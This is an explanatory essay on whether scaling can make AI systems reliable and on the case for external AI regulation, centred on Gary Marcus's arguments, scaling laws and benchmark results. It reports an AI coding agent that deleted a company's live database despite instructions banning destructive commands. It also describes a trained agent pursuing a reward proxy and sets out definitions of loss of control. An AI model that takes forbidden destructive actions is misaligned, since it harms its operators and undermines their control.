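# The case for stricter external regulation of AI, and the dispute over whether scaling can make AI systems reliable

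## What reliability, control, scaling and external regulation mean

External regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules that a body outside the developer sets, checks and enforces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided in part by experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law.

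People who want stricter rules disagree about why. Some think today's systems fail too often and too unpredictably, and that making them bigger will not fix this. Others think the systems are becoming too capable for anyone to control. Their opponents include people who expect systems to become reliable as they grow, and people who think new rules would do more harm than good. All of them are arguing about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

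### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The network learns its rules from data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed it text from across the internet, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters each time a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but plausible text may be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Some legal briefs have cited non-existent precedents that a model hallucinated.

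In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces an answer or an action and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks the score reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Either way, training rewards high scores, and the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

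On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes this possible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company behind the Claude models, describes the harness as the part that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness works in a loop. It gives the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model generates a request, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the work is done or something stops it.

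The harness also holds the agent's memory, its permissions and any built-in checks. For that reason, the United Nations University, the UN's research body, argues that a buyer learns too little about an agent from tests of the model alone. A strong model can do badly on long tasks without structured memory and a way to recover from errors, and a weaker model can be more dependable if its harness restricts destructive actions.

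### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it does what it can do, across repeated runs, rewordings and conditions. An average score mixes the two.

Two systems can both average 80% on the same 100 tasks in different ways. System A solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20. System B has an 80% chance of solving any task at each attempt. Over ten runs, System A solves its 80 tasks every time. System B's probability of solving a given task all ten times is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it solves only around 11 of the 100 tasks on every run.

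If we instead count the tasks each system solves at least once in ten runs, System A still solves 80, but System B solves practically all 100, because its chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. B is therefore more capable than A but less reliable, even though their averages are identical.

Which one is better depends on the job. The owner of System A can learn which 20 tasks to give to a person. The owner of System B has to check every result, every time. But a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works might well prefer B, and Anthropic draws the same line: a single success is enough for some tools, while customers of a support agent expect it to work every time. (The sum assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, with some tasks almost always right and others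 close to a coin toss.)

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a measure. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A scores 1 on every task and System B scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency has to be read alongside capability.

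The Princeton group borrows its wider scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Besides consistency, the scheme covers robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rephrases the request or a tool times out), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how often the agent breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are). The group leaves safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

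The time horizon, a popular measure, needs careful interpretation for the same reason. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the software tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, the best systems of 2025 reached just over two hours at a 50% success rate and about 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures are out of date, but the roughly fivefold gap between them shows how much a headline figure depends on the success rate used. Many uses would require a rate far above 80%.

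### Unreliability and loss of control

Control is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to keep it within its instructions and to stop it. An agent that fails at its task is unreliable, but it may still be under control, like a research assistant that invents a citation. An agent can also do its task very well while out of control, as when a coding agent finishes its work by using a password its owner had told it not to use.

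Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" across research papers and policy documents for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no settled meaning. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes systems that deviate from their operators' rules or go beyond the intended scope. The agent with the forbidden password may well count under the Senate definition, but it falls far short of the international report's. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. Deviation covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with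 difficulty, and strict loss of control covers permanent catastrophe, up to human extinction.

Some real incidents cannot be clearly classed as either unreliability or loss of control. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that, according to Tom's Hardware, makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) relays the account of the company's chief executive, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then deleted the live data, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

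This was both a bad failure at the task and a breach of an explicit limit. It looks like what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that the incident ended well, with help from the cloud provider, Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live environment from the test one.

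The remedy depends on that diagnosis. A better model would be less likely to issue such a command. A confirmation step, or a token that worked only in the test environment, would have stopped this deletion whatever the model did. The written ban neither made the command less likely nor stopped the deletion. An instruction is more text for the model to process and, unlike a permission setting, can't block an action.

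### Scaling

Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters, either during training or when the model answers. Ten years ago the term could safely be taken to refer only to training, but scaling now takes three forms.

Scaling pre-training means using a bigger network, more text and more chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. Researchers have found regular relationships between such inputs and a model's performance, known as scaling laws. Scaling reinforcement learning means giving the model many more rounds of scored practice, which is easiest where a computer can do the scoring. The third form of scaling leaves the trained model unchanged and uses more computing power while it answers. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or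 generate several attempts and compare them.

That last form can improve the reliability of only one of the two imaginary systems. If System B gets three attempts at a task and a perfect checker picks out a correct one, its success rate rises from 80% to 99.2%. Without a checker, somebody still has to work out which attempt to trust. System A gains nothing from more attempts, since it fails the same 20 tasks each time. How much extra computing power improves reliability therefore depends on what kind of failures a system has and on whether anyone can easily recognise a right answer.

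It also means a model's abilities can change after its release. A test that allows a minute of computation per question does not show what the same model can do with an hour.

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the three forms of scaling as one. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains came increasingly from later training and from computing power at the time of use, though larger pre-training runs also continued to help. Evidence that pre-training is yielding less therefore does not show that scaling as a whole has stalled. Improvements in the harness can also make a product more dependable, so a company that reports such progress still has to show that scaling caused it. Some critics want to go beyond harnesses to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. A harness that runs a program to check a model's arithmetic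 already does this to some extent, so both supporters of scaling and advocates of neurosymbolic AI can claim its successes.

Recursive self-improvement, another term used in discussions of the pace of progress, means AI systems building more capable successors. If this began to happen, there could be less time to test each generation of models.

### From self-regulation to a power to block a release

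Self-regulation is at the light end of oversight. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes companies setting their own standards, with reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies holding them to those standards. The paper compares four settings for governing AI models in use and rates self-regulation the weakest. Some of the verification methods it examines need a trusted third party to vouch for the result, and a purely self-regulating industry has none.

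Disclosure rules are the first step into legal regulation. They require a developer to publish or report information, such as its safety policy or a serious incident, but leave decisions to the company. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites an article by Guha and others that groups registration with disclosure, auditing and licensing. A company registers by putting itself or its model on an official list, so that an authority knows whom to ask for information.

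An audit reviews whether a company or system conforms to a standard, so a developer can pass an honest audit if the standard is undemanding. The auditor may be on the company's own staff or may be an outside evaluator, a tester or auditor who does not work for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that lawmakers could require audits above a certain threshold, in addition to existing disclosure duties. It also notes the difficulty of deciding what standard to audit against, besides the company's own policies and existing regulations.

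Licensing reverses the burden of proof. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes a definition of a licence scheme under which products and services are unlawful until whoever wants to develop, sell or use them "has proven otherwise". Industry has not always opposed licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the research organisation RAND, Jason Matheny, both supported licensing requirements before the US Senate.

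An authority can have the power to block a release with or without a licensing system. Without licensing, developers can release by default, and the authority has to find a reason to intervene and act in time. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, argues that automated compliance checks cannot replace bodies with the power to approve, restrict or halt deployment, because somebody has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

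Liability in court falls outside this range because nobody checks the system beforehand. A court decides after the harm who must pay, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care. Liability works poorly where fault is hard to trace. In a case like PocketOS, a judge might have to divide fault among the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the cloud provider and the company that handed out the access token. Lawmakers can also offer developers protection from liability in return for submitting to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

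The dispute over AI regulation involves a technical question, whether any form of scaling can make AI systems reliable, and a political one, who should check the systems in the meantime and with what powers. Answering the first does not settle the second. Someone who expects scaling to produce highly reliable systems may want strict licensing for that reason, fearing what such systems could do outside their limits. Someone else may expect errors to persist and still prefer to leave oversight to customers and courts.

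## The case for regulation from unreliable systems

The best-known version of this case comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has also founded AI companies. He thinks that systems such as ChatGPT are too unreliable for the number of people who use them, and he doesn't expect bigger models to fix that. He has made the argument in essays, Senate testimony and a book. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

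1. A language model produces text that is likely, given the text it learned from. It has no separate record of what is true to check its output against.
2. Its failures are therefore hard to predict, even for the people who built it.
3. Making the model bigger does not remove these failures.
4. Companies release the models anyway, and other people bear much of the cost when the models fail.
5. Self-regulation has not stopped this.
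6. So somebody outside the companies has to check the systems, with the legal power to act on what they find.

The first three premises are claims about the technology that experiments could in principle refute. The fourth is partly an observable fact, since companies do release systems with known faults. It also claims that companies have too little incentive to prevent failures when they don't bear the consequences. The fifth is also about incentives, though the industry's record is evidence for or against it. The conclusion is a judgement about policy, and it holds only if outside checks would work better than what exists now.

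The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. If scaling makes models reliable in ten years, premise 3 is false, but people will have used unreliable systems until then, so there is still a case for temporary regulation. Premise 1 only explains premise 2, so if it is wrong but failures are just as hard to predict, a regulator has the same problem. Premise 4 matters more, because if companies paid in full for the harm their systems caused, they would already have a strong reason to prevent it, and there would be much less need for a regulator.

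### Why a fluent system invents things

Marcus gave a Senate subcommittee an example of premise 1 on 16 May 2023, when he described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist (Hendrix's *Transcript*, 2023, a rush transcript of the hearing). In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he calls such systems "autocomplete on steroids". Each part of the chatbot's answer resembles real text, because newspapers do report accusations against professors, and people who write about such cases do cite newspapers. A model can put these parts together without looking up whether the article exists.

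The claim that models hold no record of the truth is too strong if taken literally, because a model that reliably names the capital of France must have stored that fact somewhere in its parameters. But the same process also produces imaginary articles, in the same confident prose, so a user can't tell from the answer alone whether it is real or invented.

The unpredictability in premise 2 also arises because nobody knows how these models generalise, which Marcus called the biggest scientific challenge in understanding them. A model may answer an exam question correctly because it can work out the answer, or because the question and its answer were in the training data. In the second case, a high score is very little evidence of how the model will do on a new question. Marcus told the senators that outsiders can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what the developer trained the model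 on.

### How the argument developed

Premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's language models. He argued that it works best where rough answers are enough and is poorly suited to jobs where a rare mistake has serious consequences. He also questioned how far people could rely on scaling laws. These are observed regularities that may stop holding, and they describe how well a model predicts text, which can improve without the model becoming more truthful.

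Models became far more capable after 2022, so the "wall" in the title was a bad forecast if it meant that progress would stop. The argument has held up better. The case for regulation needs only the narrower claim that reliability doesn't automatically improve with capability. Some researchers have offered a proof that errors are unavoidable, but the case doesn't depend on it. Marcus has kept to a version of the narrower claim. Fortune's page of his articles, *Gary Marcus*, lists a February 2025 commentary on the failure of "pure scaling" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The word "pure" makes the claim considerably narrower, and so easier to defend but harder to test, because a system that improved through tools and a better harness as well as more computing power would not be a counterexample.

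In March 2023 the argument moved from engineering to policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Some people signed because they feared machines that could outthink humanity. Marcus also signed, but he wrote that month in his post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his immediate worry was mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that were widely deployed.

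The pause was an odd remedy for that worry, since it would have left in place the mediocre systems already in use. The letter also asked developers to work with lawmakers on new regulators, auditing and liability for harm, requests that suited him better.

Two months later he testified to the Senate alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus warned of a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, inadequate regulation and inherent unreliability. His warning did not depend on machines becoming superhuman, and he told the senators that AGI was not close and might take 50 years.

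Marcus's evidence at the hearing was a list of incidents. Besides the law professor's case, he described a system available to millions of children that advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Such cases show that serious failures happen but not how often, and a system with millions of users will produce some terrible answers even at a very low error rate. Marcus can partly answer this objection, because even a low error rate causes a lot of harm across so many users. But a regulator deciding whether a system was good enough for release would need to know the rate.

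He was blunter about incentives, saying that the companies' preferred plan came down to "trust us". He pointed to OpenAI's history. It began with a promise to benefit humanity free of any need for financial return, and seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. Competition between Microsoft and Google over search had then pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight.

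Altman, by contrast, told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, with outside experts involved, and that the model was more likely to answer truthfully than any comparable model in wide use. Both accounts may be accurate, since voluntary effort can reduce failures and still leave too many. Premise 5 requires only that too many remain. Neither man could compare the existing AI industry with a regulated one, because no regulated AI industry existed.

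Altman's later record is better evidence for premise 5 than anything Marcus said that day. At the hearing, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements. Two years later, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reported that he had abandoned his calls for caution. By autumn 2026, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he was among several chief executives who agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Whatever his reasons, the public can't rely on a safeguard that depends on one executive's current opinion.

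Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, put more weight on premise 4. In a passage Hendrix quotes in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Marcus complains that companies cause harms such as misinformation and voice-clone fraud "without them paying a nickel". Economists call such harms externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction, as when a factory dumps waste into a river.

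The comparison fits some AI failures better than others. The law professor was not a customer of the company whose chatbot accused him, so he could not cancel or switch to a competitor. PocketOS, whose database a coding agent deleted, had chosen its tool and could switch to another. Business customers also have contracts and can demand better. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for harm to third parties and to consumers who can't judge the answers they get, and weakest for companies that buy AI for their own use.

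In May 2026, Marcus, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques complained in the title of a Fortune article that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and "no good test for any of them". Their complaint was about the quality of legislation, whereas in 2023 the difficulty had been getting any at all.

Former employees of leading AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic the month before. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes him as saying, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet". Marcus, who urged a pause on generative AI around the time of the hearing, disputed that claim.

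His two positions are consistent because generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is one branch of the field, and Marcus has long exempted others. In his *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), written answers to senators' follow-up questions, he named GPS route planning and traditional search engines as AI that poses no particular threat to teenagers. People know how to control a route planner. On his account, society could halt generative AI, which he considers unreliable, and keep the rest.

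His premises support outside checks, but to justify a pause, he also needs to show that no check available in the meantime would be good enough.

### The remedies

Senator John Kennedy asked Marcus for two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts before new medicines may go on sale. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* also records his second proposal, a nimble agency to monitor what happens after release. His third, reported in Hygo News' *Kennedy*, was money for safety research, so that funding would go to making models more trustworthy as well as bigger. GeekWire later reported that he had also suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of a regulator to follow.

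The written replies describe how the review would work. A company that wanted to deploy a system widely would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would keep checking for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. Marcus wanted the government to make companies comply, and he also proposed a global agency to coordinate policy between countries.

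Under Marcus's plan, scrutiny increases with the number of people exposed. At the hearing, Altman proposed licensing models above a capability threshold, which would cover different systems. A mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users would face Marcus's full review but might not need Altman's licence. A very powerful model that a company used only internally would need Altman's licence but might never face Marcus's review. This gap in Marcus's plan will not much bother someone who worries about unreliable products, but someone who worries about loss of control will think the internal model is the most important case.

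Marcus also asked for licensing, but for a different purpose. He wanted generative systems to be licensed and their output watermarked with a hidden signal that identifies the system that produced it, so that investigators could trace harm to its source. His licence would thus mainly identify a system, while the safety review would assess whether it was safe to release.

Tracing harm matters because Marcus wants companies to be held liable for it, as well as wanting an agency. He wrote that the drafters of existing law did not anticipate systems that can cause large-scale harm and whose workings are largely opaque. He wanted companies to be liable for indirect harm too, such as when someone uses their tools to mass-produce misinformation. He did not think lawsuits alone would be enough, and told Senator Josh Hawley that they would be too slow.

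One strength of the FDA comparison is that drug trials measure what happens to patients, so doctors have been able to use many medicines without knowing how they work. Regulators could in principle test an opaque AI model the same way. But the FDA approves a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose. A general-purpose chatbot has no stated use, and people ask it about subjects as different as tax, heartbreak and chest pain.

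The argument also contains a tension, because the more unpredictable a model's failures are, the stronger the case for testing it before release, but the less a tester can promise afterwards. Marcus's proposals partly address this, since audits, monitoring and liability all deal with failures that the first review missed. His rhetoric fits less well. He told the Senate that nobody could "remotely guarantee" that current systems were safe, yet he proposed a regime that would balance risks against benefits, as the FDA does when it approves drugs without a guarantee of safety.

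He wants a different kind of AI as well as regulation. Since before the 2022 essay, he has argued for neurosymbolic systems. If a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a language model on its own generates a likely answer. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network would pick out the names of the medicines and pass them to an ordinary program, which would look up the pair in a database that pharmacists maintain. The answer would have a source that a person could check and, if necessary, correct.

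That would fix premise 1 for questions of this type, but some errors would remain because the network still has to read the question. If it mistakes one medicine for another with a similar name, the database returns an accurate answer about the wrong drug. Many questions also have no database that can answer them. In 2023 Marcus himself thought that systems able to reason about human values were a long way off and wanted public money for the research. He now counts the harnesses around AI agents as support for his approach.

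One of his proposals would have used the law to push developers in this direction. He suggested a deadline of perhaps three years, after which "pure black box systems" that could not identify and pay the creators behind their output would lose legal access to copyrighted material. This was a copyright rule, but it would also have penalised a type of design. A safety review would assess only whether the result was safe enough, leaving the choice of design to the developer. Unlike a safety review, the copyright deadline makes sense only if developers can soon build a more transparent system.

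### Why regulate the developer

All software has faults. Governments regulate the software in aircraft and medical devices because a fault there can kill someone, but they don't require word processors to pass a safety review. So unreliability alone can't justify special rules for AI developers. Marcus needs to show how AI differs from ordinary software, and in his Senate replies he gives two differences, opacity and scale.

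Ordinary software can also fail on a large scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, but engineers found the defective file within hours and issued a replacement. When a chatbot invents an accusation against a professor, the developer has no such file to replace. Blocking the professor's name covers only that case, and training the model further may change its behaviour elsewhere. Opacity is therefore a more important difference between language models and ordinary software than scale, and scale makes it worse.

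Even so, opacity might justify rules only for the people who use AI in dangerous settings, and not for developers. Montgomery argued for something similar at the 2023 hearing, saying that Congress should govern "specific use cases" rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. On this view, a hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients should have to meet a high standard that wouldn't apply to a company using the same model to suggest names for a new biscuit.

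IBM's approach works well when a business stands between the model and the public. The business can choose the task, limit the model's permissions and assign someone to check its output. A general chatbot has no such intermediary. Users decide what the system is for as they type their questions, and only the company that runs the chatbot, often its developer, can make the answers safer.

Another reason to put duties on developers is that they have information nobody else can get. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, suggested scorecards or "nutrition labels" for AI models and mentioned that a US government institute already ran an accuracy test for face recognition. Marcus agreed, but warned that a label would mean little unless testers knew what was in the training data, because a model may have memorised the test. A hospital can study its own patients and procedures, but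 it can't find out what a model learned from unless the developer discloses it.

This argument supports compulsory disclosure and access for outside evaluators more strongly than it supports a power to block releases. That power can be justified only if some failures would do too much damage before anyone could correct them. Marcus believes this about misinformation and elections, among other things. This is the least well supported part of his case, because the evidence he gave the Senate consisted mostly of individual incidents and early research on persuasion, some of it not yet peer-reviewed.

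### People who would regulate a reliable system too

Some people who want external regulation of AI put less emphasis on unreliability. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, testified to a City Council committee about MyCity, the city's online portal for public services, whose chatbot had given people incorrect information. In *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (2024), she objects to commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and their lack of accountability to the public.

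Marcus would see the chatbot as an example of what language models do, while Brennan was more interested in who is accountable for it. According to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Kate Brennan, Associate Director of AI Now Institute* (2024), she warned that private firms escape accountability when public AI projects fail, and she criticised the city for favouring outside contracts over in-house technology jobs. Neither a pre-release review nor a better model would meet that objection, because even a chatbot that never made a mistake would leave the city dependent on a private supplier.

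At the 2026 hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that campaigns on surveillance and data protection, urged the Council to address harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026). Greater accuracy may not prevent harms to privacy, because a system that correctly infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, and sells that information, is working as its owner intended.

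## The case that scaling will make systems reliable

Marcus's third premise, that making a model bigger does not remove its failures, contradicts the belief behind most AI investment. Marcus (2025) estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and more chips would lead to AGI.

That belief is mainly about capability. People who hold it expect reliability to follow, because a model with practice in more situations should meet fewer new ones, and a model that can do a task easily should fail at it less often than one that can barely do it. When an agent's success rate on a task improves from 80% to 99%, its score on the Princeton group's consistency measure rises from 0.36 to 0.96.

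### Sutton's lesson and Amodei's hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known defence of scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that rely on what researchers know about a subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

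Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps at first. He thinks progress then levels off, because the hand-built parts make it harder to use the extra computing power that becomes available every year.

Sutton's essay recommends two methods, learning and search, so it is broader than the argument for bigger neural networks that people often take it to be. A chess program's search, for example, follows explicit rules that a programmer wrote. Sutton also criticizes language models. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of his objection to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel.

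Amodei has believed in scaling since 2017, when he wrote a document titled *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, and he told Patel that he still holds to it. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and a couple of technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. It covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, because earning rewards and predicting the next word are both objectives of this kind.

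Amodei says reinforcement learning now shows the pattern that pre-training showed earlier. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same number of points. Patel objected that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Amodei's argument about generalisation bears more directly on reliability. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. Amodei expects the same to happen in reinforcement learning as companies move from maths contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. If he is right, the strange failures that Marcus complains about come from narrow training, and broader training will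 fix many of them.

Dario Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He had two doubts, one about events such as an invasion of Taiwan and the other about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would manage these tasks too, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. The second doubt matters for reliability because no program can reliably score medical advice either.

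### What scaling laws predict

The evidence for the pre-training part of the hypothesis comes from scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the version that researchers call the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. L is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

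N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term A/N^a is the loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss from limited data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. The DeepMind team's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name comes after "My sister is called". E limits how well a system can predict text, but it doesn't by itself force the system to say false things, since the system can decline to answer.

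Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a size term of 0.083, a data term of 0.163 and a total loss of about 1.94. A network ten times larger would cut the size term to about 46% of its value, since 10^−0.34 is about 0.46. The data term and E would stay the same, so the total loss would fall only to about 1.89. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the reduction never reaches zero, and developers can estimate it before they spend the money.

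A lower loss, L, does not necessarily mean fewer failures on a task, because L averages over all tokens and most of them have little to do with whether an answer is right. In a page of medical advice, the token that matters most may be one digit in the dose. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at style and common phrases without getting better at doses. It also learns to predict text as people write it, including their mistakes.

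Small improvements in accuracy can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. A model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step will finish the task about 37% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the model will finish about 90% of the time. An improvement too small to notice in a single answer could therefore make an unreliable agent fairly dependable.

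In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried to link computing power directly to test scores. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models with a given pre-training budget. The curves are S-shaped, so scores rise with computing power and then level off. At 10^24 calculations, a modest budget by current standards, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

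On four of the six benchmarks, curves based on older models fitted newer ones well, so computing power was a good guide to the score a well-trained model could reach. In mathematics, newer models scored above the old curve with the same pre-training computing power, which means something else had improved. Larger models quite often scored below smaller ones before the later stages of training. All these scores are averages, so they don't show how consistent a model is from one run to the next.

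### What happened to the scepticism

Marcus, a leading sceptic, wrote his 2025 article just after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. He found that Grok 3 still invented things, such as an earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. He wrote that AI companies were making only "mild improvements". He expected that giving models more time to reason would help for a while, but mainly in mathematics and code, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data.

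Improvements since then have been large. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained people solved each puzzle. Leading models scored around 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, reported that the best entry in that year's competition, which limited teams' computing power, scored 24%. ARC Prize's results page shows 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 that November.

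Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Epoch corrected the problem set during this period, so the first and last figures come from different versions, but the corrections could explain only a small part of the rise.

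Marcus was more accurate about where the gains would come. Puzzles and mathematics problems have definite answers that a program can check. Results on other work are more mixed, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on its own tests, and the model's overall score matched its predecessor's. On questions it could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 92% for its predecessor. But it did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A bank that relied on the old model could not safely assume that the new one would work better.

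### Whether scale produced the gains

Marcus also disputes the cause of the progress. In an interview published in November 2026 and discussed in a column in the news outlet Infobae, he said that nobody simply makes language models bigger any more, although companies let the public think they still do. He said companies have surrounded their models with traditional programming since late 2023.

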